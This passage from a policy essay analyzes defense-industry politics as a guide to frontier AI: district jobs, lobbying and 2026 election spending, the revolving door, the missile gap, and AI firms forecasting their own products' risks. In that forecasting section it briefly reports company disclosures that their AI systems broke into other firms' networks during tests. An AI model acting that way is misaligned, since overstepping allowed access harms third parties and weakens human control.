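The overall effect on votes is less clear. Republicans averaged 0.88 on Thorpe's score and Democrats 0.41, so party still predicted votes very well. Many attempts to cut spending also failed by margins that local jobs could hardly explain. In June 1997, for example, the House rejected a 5% cut in the defense bill by 332 votes to 89. But days later, an amendment to stop buying parts for more B-2 bombers failed by only 216 to 209. Four members changing sides would have reversed that result, so a lobby that can move a few dozen votes has real power over particular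 weapons.

Population density is also a rough guide to dependence on defense spending. Thorpe's list of 83 dependent districts in 2005 and 2006 starts with Alaska, a plausible case, but it also includes Anna Eshoo's Silicon Valley seat, which had ten defense facilities and many other employers. A link between facilities and votes doesn't show which came first, since the Pentagon may prefer to send work to places whose members already support it.

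Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026), in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, compared dozens of opinion surveys with the military orders each state received. From 1951 to 1953, people in the states that gained most from those orders were over five percentage points more likely to support the Korean War than those in the states that gained least, with overall support at about 49%. In 1950, before the orders arrived, support in the states that later gained most was no higher than elsewhere, so the orders probably increased support for the war, rather than support attracting the orders.

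In the 1950s Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did, but by the 1980s the parties had switched places. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, connects the switch to defense work moving toward the South and West while those regions were becoming Republican. Other issues, including Vietnam, also divided the parties over those decades, so jobs are probably only part of the explanation.

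### What data centers do for a district

Frontier AI firms have little like a missile plant to offer a congressional district. Their best-paid researchers mostly live in a few large cities. Their data centers are spread across the country but employ few people once they are running. The table adds a data center with 150 permanent staff to the invented example.

| Employer | Permanent jobs | Share of a county with 20,000 jobs | Share of a county with 1,000,000 jobs |
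| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile plant | 2,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Data center | 150 | 0.75% | 0.015% |

Even in the small county, the data center employs fewer than one in 100 workers. Kuziemko and colleagues found that ordinary military orders during the Cold War created manufacturing jobs, while research contracts had much weaker effects or none. The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI firms for prototypes, software and advice look more like the research contracts, which suggests that they too may create few jobs.

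Data centers also reverse the usual politics of a government program. Taxpayers nationwide pay for a missile, and the town that builds it gets the wages. A data center benefits users and shareholders nationwide, while its neighbors worry about their electricity bills and water supply.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voter opposition to data centers helped shape key races in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, so data centers may have decided few seats on their own. Still, a member with a new data center may now have to worry about constituents who want it gone, whereas Leggett had to worry about constituents who wanted the submarine work to stay.

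AI could still build some local support. If a data center pays a quarter of a county's property tax, the county government depends on it even though few voters work there. Construction crews are much larger than the permanent staff, but they leave after a year or two. Chip factories and power plants offer steadier jobs. The managers of a joint AI effort could also spread the money on purpose. Thorpe notes that researchers have long suspected weapons makers of scattering subcontracts to win votes. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is already well structured for this, because it works through national laboratories in many states and hands out hundreds of awards.

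But that would take years and much more public money than Genesis has so far. For now, the firms have to rely on connections and campaign money.

### Who gained when the military budget jumped

It is hard to tell whether political connections win contracts, because large and capable firms tend to have both. The attacks of September 11, 2001 offered a way to study the question, because they led to a war that no company had planned for. Defense contracts grew from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion the next year. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) compared how firms fared depending on whether they already had political connections.

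| Type of connection | Growth in contracts for firms that had it | Growth for firms that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% |
| Campaign contributions | 40% | 12% |
| Board members with ties to the Pentagon | 55% | 14% |

A typical firm in the study had $1.9 million in defense contracts before the attacks. Ağca and Igan calculate that such a firm gained about $880,000 if it lobbied and $215,000 if it did not.

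Among the firms that lobbied, the gains went mainly to those that were small or performing poorly, which were badly placed to help with a sudden war. Lobbying was also linked to larger gains when contracts received less scrutiny. These details count against the explanation that the firms that lobbied were simply better at their work or able to expand faster. Ağca and Igan think favoritism explains most of the pattern, but they say their data cannot prove cause and effect. A lobbyist who knows the procurement rules may also just help a client write a better bid.

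The pattern also appears outside the United States. Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024) studied governments around the world and found that politically connected firms were more likely to win contracts, and won larger ones.

Scrutiny is the most relevant detail for AI because the Pentagon's agreements with AI firms are partly secret. If connections matter most when contracts get little scrutiny, they would matter in these agreements.

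### Officials who move to contractors

Many of the connections between government and defense contractors come from former officials who take jobs with the contractors. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found 2,435 former senior and procurement officials from the Defense Department working at 52 contractors, according to *Brass Parachutes*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A report from Senator Warren's office counted at least 672 former officials at the 20 largest contractors in 2021, according to Truthout's *Warren Report Reveals Vast Pentagon-to-Defense Contractor Lobbying Pipeline*. The two counts cover different sets of companies and officials, so the lower number does not mean the practice declined.

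In the worst case, an official does a company a favor and the company rewards the official with a job. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, inflated the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease from Boeing, later took a job there, and served nine months in prison. The case is famous partly because it is unusual. Companies may more often hire officials for what they know, including whom to contact in government.

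Emery and Faccio (2024) ran the broadest test of the two explanations in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They traced the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018, and looked for earlier work at any of 187 federal agencies, military and civilian. They then followed each firm's contracts with each agency from year to year, which let them separate the effect of a new hire from the firm's general success and from changes in the agency's budget.

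After a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, it was 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring someone who had left earlier made no difference, which suggests that firms benefit from recent knowledge or current contacts.

Emery and Faccio found only weak signs of favors repaid with jobs. Firms were also about 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the official arrived, but this advantage was no greater for firms that hired the most powerful officials, who had the most to trade. A firm may also hire someone to carry out work it has already won. In a summary for ProMarket (2025), they add that illegal deals may be too rare to show up in such a broad study.

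Even if every hire was legal, taxpayers seem to have lost, because expertise that a public agency had paid to develop helped its suppliers charge it more. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simple contracts, which the parties should have had the least reason to change.

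People have also started moving between the military and AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. In 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, one of them from OpenAI. A few appointments do not show that anybody received special treatment, and nobody has yet studied AI contracts the way Emery and Faccio studied contracts in general. Few former officials have bought frontier AI so far because the Pentagon has only been buying it for a short time.

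### AI money in Washington

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). By Ağca and Igan's figures, the whole defense sector spent a little over $120 million on lobbying in 2022. The comparison overstates AI lobbying, because much of the $130 million came from companies such as Microsoft and Meta that lobby on many other issues too.

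Frontier AI firms still spend less than the older technology giants, but they are catching up:

- Eleven technology companies together spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One that Fortune (2026) reported.
- Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported.
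- OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. About half of everything the three have spent since the start of 2024 came in 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

These sums are small for companies valued so highly. The money pays for meetings with lawmakers and help drafting bills, and Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it in October 2026. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

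Much larger sums went into elections, where the AI industry split over regulation. Most of the money passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. An OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI supplied much of the money for the largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor more oversight. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

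The head of a group that favors regulation told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That was no longer true after Anthropic's donations, though opponents of regulation still had more money.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. They spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. The figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Bores lost in June. He said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is true, though a losing candidate has reason to say so. Legislators elsewhere may have concluded that writing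 an AI bill can draw millions of dollars in spending against them.

### What the money bought

In the general election, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the vote, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was the AI committees' largest bet of the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which opposed the AI super PACs, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

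White's totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money, and AI's share of the losses may be modest. Sledge's analysis found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Unless the AI committees spent heavily in the last week, much of the money that backed losing candidates must have come from cryptocurrency companies.

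The committees did better in races that were never in doubt. White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these wins in safe seats pad the committees' record and are worthless as a measure of power over elections. The spending may still win influence. Ağca and Igan note that companies can benefit in particular from giving to candidates who go on to win. A member who was always going to win may still return the call of someone who helped. The unspent $34 million also gives members of the new Congress a reason to be careful.

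The elections therefore show that AI money can't reliably determine who sits in Congress, at least when voters are already angry about AI. They provide less evidence about its influence on members once they are in office.

The fight over state AI laws is a better test of that. Many AI companies want Congress to override these laws so that they don't have to follow different rules in different states. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a huge budget bill. State officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an executive order that could not repeal state laws but told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

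States kept legislating. The Illinois law of July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York has opened registration for developers under its RAISE Act, which grew out of Bores's bill, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, even though the industry spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress.

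The Senate vote was public, easy to understand and unpopular with state officials in every member's home state. Few technology companies employed enough people in those states to give senators a reason to accept the criticism, which probably hurt the AI industry. Classified contracts and lines in appropriations bills attract far less attention, so the industry's failure over state laws gives little reassurance about them.

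### When a company asks for rules

Before 2025 people mostly worried that AI companies would capture policy by keeping regulation weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies shape which problems officials think about. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. These counts show how many interviews mentioned each channel, not whether it had changed a policy.

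Anthropic has since drawn the opposite accusation, that it wants strong regulation for selfish reasons. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, applied this argument to AI when he told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier AI firms, place evaluators inside their laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Firms would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios,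 *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

Sacks had already made this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. There is a reasonable argument for the charge. A risk assessment costs a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, so the expense is a greater burden on a startup. Officials who can block a training run can also stop a newcomer from catching up. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, so it would gain if the law made customers value care.

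Amodei's defenders can answer most of these criticisms. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California and New York already apply their strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei pointed to California's threshold when he replied to Sacks in 2025. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading firm most, because its rivals could use those two or three months to catch up. Anthropic has also spent heavily and openly on a position that made it enemies in the administration, which a company seeking the administration's favor would be unlikely to do.

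Amodei runs one of the companies he wants to regulate, and Sacks has made his career as a technology investor. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments, but they don't show whose argument is right.

Capture is different from self-interest. Amodei proposes creating or strengthening a public overseer, so Sacks is predicting that this overseer would be captured. His prediction is weak for the waiting period, which a regulator could enforce by checking dates. It is stronger for the evaluators inside the laboratories, who would work alongside people who earn far more than they do and might one day hire them. Emery and Faccio's results are a warning about what could follow. Amodei's proposal would be easier to trust if it barred evaluators from taking jobs at the firms for some years after their evaluation work ends.

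### Rivals with something in common

Executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, according to Axios. Sacks's side thinks an industry whose leaders all want the same rules looks like a cartel. But competitors would also agree if they had each seen the same danger in their own laboratories. An outsider can therefore learn very little from agreement among firms unless the firms support something that would cost them money.

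AI companies disagree on most questions. People close to OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the same House primary. A lobby this divided is unlikely to capture Congress, and the split gives legislators some freedom, because they can find rich backers whether or not they want to regulate AI.

Weapons makers compete for shares of the defense budget, but they all benefit when it is large. Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete to build the next fighter, and neither wants Congress to decide that the country can do without one. Frontier AI firms have been fighting mostly about rules, on which their interests differ, because the government has not yet been an important source of income for any of them. If Congress paid for a large joint AI effort, they would share an interest in defending its budget.

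OpenAI and Anthropic both donated to the Genesis Mission in the same autumn that they paid for opposing campaigns. This is a small sign that they can disagree about safety tests and still both want the government to buy more AI, build more power plants and support more research.

Leading the Future and Public First Action disagree about how closely the government should watch frontier AI firms, but neither has much reason to support a candidate who wants to cancel a joint AI effort altogether. After the spending on Bores, such a candidate would need to raise a great deal of money elsewhere. The rivalry therefore also leaves the case for cancellation largely out of the argument that voters hear.

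## How technical experts and secrecy shape what officials believe

Jobs and campaign money give legislators reasons to support a program. But with a new technology, legislators and officials first have to judge what it can do and how much of it the country needs. Few can do this alone, and many of the experts who could advise them build the technology for a living.

### How officials come to rely on builders

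Suppose a defense official has to decide whether to buy an AI system that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The official can't judge how good the system is, or how good China's version might be, and so asks the company that makes it. The company's engineers describe the threat, because they know better than most people what an adversary could do with such a system, and then present their own system as the remedy. They can do this without lying, because people who have spent ten years on a technology usually think it is important.

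Outsiders such as academics and journalists would normally correct any exaggeration, but they have little information to work from because the government classifies the details of the threat and the company treats the details of the product as a trade secret. Most of the people who are allowed to see both work for the agency or its suppliers.

The official's own colleagues could still object, as long as some of them know the subject. But agency staff learn by doing technical work, and they stop learning when the agency hires contractors to do it. The next official to face such a decision has fewer colleagues to ask and goes to the company sooner. This loss of skill, which Nieburg described in the 1960s, can turn an ordinary imbalance in knowledge between buyer and seller into a lasting one.

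### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead they called the missile gap. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was in fact ahead.

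American intelligence agencies shared the mistake. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 they had lowered their estimates and begun to count launchers instead of missiles. The table compares their projections with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, with figures from the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

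| Middle of the year | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force projection | Agencies' joint projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

In another estimate later in 1960, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The CIA essay calls it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The Air Force would have operated most of the missiles the United States built in response.

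Self-interest explains only part of the error. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had reason to prefer a low number, yet their figure was still about 12 times too high. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who advised the White House, was not in the missile business, but he thought the Soviet Union would "quite certainly" have close to 100 missiles by the end of 1959, according to *Memorandum From Briber to Killian*.

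The agencies had monitored Soviet test flights and knew a fair amount about the missile itself, but they had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making. A briefing note from February 1961, included in the CIA history, calls the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". It says that analysts would rather have given no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to stay silent.

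They also decided that finding no missile bases did not mean there were none. This was reasonable while the United States had photographed so little of the Soviet Union, but it made their estimate very hard to refute. In April 1960 a working group of officers and analysts concluded that the Soviet test range was the only operational site. Officials responded by forming a permanent group to keep searching.

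The agencies kept their estimates secret, but both defenders and critics of the administration used the conclusions in public. Voters therefore heard the alarming numbers without the caveats, and outside experts could not examine the reasoning.

The argument ended when satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. By then, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programs for strategic attack.

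### Whom Eisenhower had in mind

The physicist Herbert York ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore before becoming the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering. In *Eisenhower's other warning*, a letter to the magazine Physics Today, York (1977) wrote that the president had used "scientific-technological elite" to mean the "hard-sell technologists" who exploited Sputnik and the missile gap.

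York described how these people worked out what the Soviet Union ought to do next, assumed that a rational rival must already be doing it, and offered to save the country from the result. He said they accused anyone who disagreed of being backward, or of caring more about the budget than about survival. York thought many of them sincerely believed that rescuing the public was their patriotic duty.

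Kistiakowsky gave a similar account. Some scientists had taken the second warning as an attack on them, but he reported that Eisenhower had told him it referred to weapons research, not science in general.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* points out that Eisenhower never publicly explained the phrase "scientific-technological elite." York was recalling events from some 15 years earlier, and he had since become a critic of the arms race. But he had worked closely with Eisenhower for three years, and his reading fits the address, in which the warning about this elite grows out of the one about the military-industrial complex. If York was right, Eisenhower was warning mainly about people with something to sell, and later writers have stretched the phrase by applying it to experts of every kind.

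York thought the problem had grown by the 1970s, when people were arguing that major weapons were too complicated for anyone but weapons experts to decide whether the country needed them. But knowing whether a rocket can hit an incoming warhead gives an engineer no special authority on whether the attempt is worth the money or the risk of provoking a rival.

### How the science advisers pushed back

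In November 1957 Eisenhower moved a committee of scientists into the White House, enlarged it, and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian led it first, and Kistiakowsky succeeded him in July 1959, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. At least half its members were reportedly Democrats, although Eisenhower was a Republican. Rigden writes in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that the members had direct access to him until he left office.

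The review of Nike-Zeus, a proposed defense against long-range missiles, is a good example of how the President's Science Advisory Committee worked. According to the committee's *Report of the AICBM Panel* (1959), the panel heard from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was developing the system. It also heard from the Air Force team working on ways to get missiles past such defenses and from researchers who designed decoys, all of whom had a professional interest in finding the system's flaws. The panel concluded that dispersing, hiding and hardening American missiles and bombers would protect them more reliably than trying to shoot down an attack. Eisenhower kept Nike-Zeus in development but refused to put it into production.

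The CIA also took advice from people with a stake in how serious the threat looked. In August 1959 it convened a panel chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from other contractors and from the Army, Navy and Air Force missile programs. In *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, Dulles told the president that these experts were "involved in our own Guided Missile Program". A frightening report would have helped their programs, but the panel made the threat look less urgent.

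They did so because they had made a prediction that could be proved wrong. In November 1958 the panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more missile tests by the following July, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the agencies had earlier suspected a crash program. Its members were now closer to the truth, though they still expected as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was far too many.

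York, who was judging his own work, wrote that the administration dealt sensibly with most of the wild ideas of those years, though some got through for a while. An obvious weakness of the arrangement was that Eisenhower used one group of unelected experts to restrain another. Rigden suggests that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on national policy, before or since. Eisenhower's fame as a general also helped, because the armed forces could hardly accuse him of ignorance about war. Later presidents did not have to keep the committee, and Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973 after several members had publicly opposed his plans.

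### How the government loses its own experts

Congress had a similar source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, and closed it in 1995 to save money. During the same decade, the Pentagon cut the staff who buy and manage its weapons from about 460,000 people to about 230,000. Some of these cuts reflected the end of the Cold War, but the cuts still left fewer people to question suppliers.

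In 2002 the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to plan the replacement of its ships and aircraft and to manage the suppliers, which included the two parent companies. The contractors lengthened eight patrol boats, whose hulls then buckled, and the Coast Guard took all eight out of service. In 2007 it began to manage the program itself and to hire the staff it needed. An agency can regain lost expertise, though the Coast Guard did so only after a public failure.

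The comparison with AI is imperfect because the government has less in-house expertise to lose. Navy yards built warships and the weapons laboratories designed bombs, so officials once had colleagues who had done the work themselves. Few civil servants have trained a frontier AI model. The government would have to build this expertise from scratch while competing for staff with companies that pay far more.

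### When government money steers research

Eisenhower also worried about the reverse, that federal money would come to dominate the country's scholars. *Eisenhower versus the Spin-off Story* (Gholz, 2011) contrasts his fear that military research would crowd out commercial innovation with the more optimistic account that military spending gave American industry its technical lead. Boeing's 707 airliner is the usual example of the optimistic account, and Aschenbrenner used it to argue that a national AI project would eventually benefit civilians.

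Gholz argues that the huge military investment in jets both helped and hurt commercial aircraft. Boeing had learned to build large jets by making bombers, and the Air Force bought tankers derived from the same prototype as the 707. But an engineer designing a bomber can't design an airliner at the same time. Military experience didn't guarantee commercial success either. Convair built jet fighters and a supersonic bomber, then lost hundreds of millions of dollars on its airliners.

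AI companies already had civilian products when the Pentagon approached them, so a joint AI effort would produce fewer spin-offs. It could also disrupt other work more, because a few thousand people do much of the frontier research and a secret program would occupy some of them.

Government money can also influence which questions scholars ask. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 Pentagon calls for grant applications issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and sort the documents, then read a selection closely.

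Widder and colleagues found that funding calls for "basic research", which is supposed to be done without a particular application in mind, often pointed applicants toward military uses. A 2024 fellowship funded "blue sky" research but required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Widder and colleagues think the "basic research" label lets researchers avoid asking how the military might use their work.

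They also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, an agency praises the progress so far, mentions a remaining difficulty, and offers more money to solve it. Agencies take many of these ideas from researchers' own promises, so the buyer and the seller encourage each other. This resembles a milder form of York's hard sell.

The study shows what the Pentagon hoped to fund, but not which applicants won funding or whether they changed their research. Some may have mentioned battlefields in proposals they would have written anyway. Still, some universities depend heavily on this money. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon, a leading center of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon.

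### When private money pays

The government is a minor source of money for frontier AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. The following year, OpenAI alone arranged to raise up to $40 billion from investors.

Eisenhower's fear of federal domination applies poorly to the researchers who build the most capable AI models, because companies pay them. But that makes them financially dependent on their employers, and many also own shares in the company they work for. Federal grants usually led to published results, whereas a company can keep its results secret, and it decides which outsiders may examine its best models and on what terms.

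This weakens the remedy Eisenhower used. Killian and Kistiakowsky came from universities, where scientists had worked on radar and the atomic bomb and understood weapons as well as the people selling them did. A professor in 2026 may understand AI theory very well but may never have had the money to train a frontier model or permission to inspect one, so few people have both the knowledge and no stake in the answer.

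A joint AI effort could combine the two dangers. Researchers would depend on federal money as well as company shares, and many researchers with no stake in the companies would gain a stake in the program.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress turned to the AI industry for advice early. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members chose as chairman Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was still on the board of its parent company. Other members included executives from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as people from government and universities. The commission met in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public.

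In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it. The commission urged the government to double nondefense spending on AI research every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. Some of that money would have gone to companies whose executives sat on the commission. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, though it found no indication that he had broken ethics rules.

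The same people had thus described both the threat and the remedy. But the commission's central claim, that AI would soon matter a great deal to national security, has held up well. It also proposed an academy to train technical experts for the government, which would have made officials less dependent on companies. Congress adopted a number of the recommendations, but by 2024 nondefense AI research was receiving roughly a tenth of the $32 billion the commission had recommended. The commission probably did more to make officials see AI as a race with China that the country could lose than to change what they spent that decade.

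### Forecasting the risks of one's own product

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four frontier AI firms required them to give this kind of advice. The Intercept reported that the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers their own future products might pose. According to the contracts, frontier labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

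Heidy Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had emphasized risks that helped the companies, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She wants independent assessments. She said that letting AI companies settle life-and-death questions of risk was a "subversion of democratic processes".

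Her objection is strongest when applied to ordinary faults. If a targeting system often mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, its maker could lose sales by saying so. But a warning that the next model might be a decisive weapon makes the product look powerful and the purchase urgent. An official who relies on companies should therefore expect to hear more about AI's power than about its unreliability.

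It is less convincing when applied to the dramatic risks. Khlaaf pointed to the companies' disclosures that their AI had broken into other firms' networks during tests, and asked whether such companies were fit to build safeguards. But those incidents also show that some alarming forecasts deserve attention, and the companies disclosed them.

A company is also badly placed to forecast some military risks. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. A good forecast needs both the builders' knowledge of the model and the armed forces' knowledge of how they use it.

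Secrecy makes these forecasts harder to check than the missile estimates were. The Pentagon ordered additional work from the companies in later versions of the contracts, but the government blacked out the descriptions of that work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The unredacted clauses show that officials arranged to receive forecasts from the companies, but not that officials believed the forecasts or consulted no one else.

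### The race as an argument against rules

AI companies also describe the threat in public, and the remedy they propose is often less regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote at the same time that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

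Abiri argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes sense only if speed gives a country a lasting lead, rules slow its companies down a lot, and the lead makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three claims. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gave up its safeguards for such a lead would soon lose the lead too.

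That is a good argument against expecting a long lead, but it may not persuade someone who wants to go faster, because even a short delay could erase a small lead. Abiri's claim that good rules can help innovation is also less well supported, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. His third point is the most important, because a faster race can leave every country with dangerous systems that it does not control. The risk depends on which rules are dropped, since removing a test of whether a system can help with biological weapons might make people less safe, while removing a pointless form would not.

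The argument for racing China on AI has the same structure as the one York described. If AI will decide the balance of power, a rational China must be racing to develop it, so the United States must race too. China may well be racing, but this reasoning would lead to that conclusion even if it weren't.

People can check part of the claim more easily than they could in 1960. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download and test, whereas American professors could not examine Soviet missiles. But published models do not reveal secret military projects or what Chinese leaders intend. The argument also doesn't always persuade lawmakers. Supporters of the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws said the country needed it to beat China, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

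### When a builder's warning deserves belief

Officials would be foolish to ignore the people who build a technology, since they usually know the most about it. A builder's warning can be true even if it also benefits the builder. An official therefore needs to know how likely the builder would have been to give the same warning if the threat were imaginary.

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed defense programs, 30 address a real threat. A builder recommends 29 of those 30 and 56 of the other 70. An independent reviewer recommends 27 of the 30 but only 14 of the other 70.

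| Advice | Programs | Programs with a real threat | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder recommends | 85 | 29 | 34% |
| Independent reviewer recommends | 41 | 27 | 66% |
| Builder advises against | 15 | 1 | 7% |

Before hearing anything, the official should put the chance of a real threat at 30%. The builder's recommendation raises it only to 34%, even though the builder missed only one real threat. The builder's advice is far more useful when it goes against the builder's interest, because it then lowers the chance to 7%.

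This is why the Hyland panel's report that the Soviets were moving at a deliberate pace deserved attention. Some AI companies have also acted against their immediate interest. Anthropic lost classified work because it insisted on contract limits, and Amodei has asked for rules that could delay his own products. But a company's interest can be hard to identify. A warning that AI is dangerous may frighten customers, impress investors or bring in government money, sometimes all at once. A company's request for a specific restriction that would hurt its own business is better evidence of sincerity than a general warning.

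Kistiakowsky's mistake shows that a reviewer with nothing to gain can still be wrong when the evidence is poor.

### Who can check the companies in late 2026

The government's main specialist body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release. Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million that year, while one company's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. In 2025 the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they trailed American ones. The missile analysts lacked this kind of direct check for years. However, the administration also told the center to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, so it is not entirely impartial.

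The government's pre-release cybersecurity tests are voluntary for developers. The Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists, supercomputers and security clearances, and they may be the best place to build expertise. But they now receive tools and computing credits from the companies they might have to judge.

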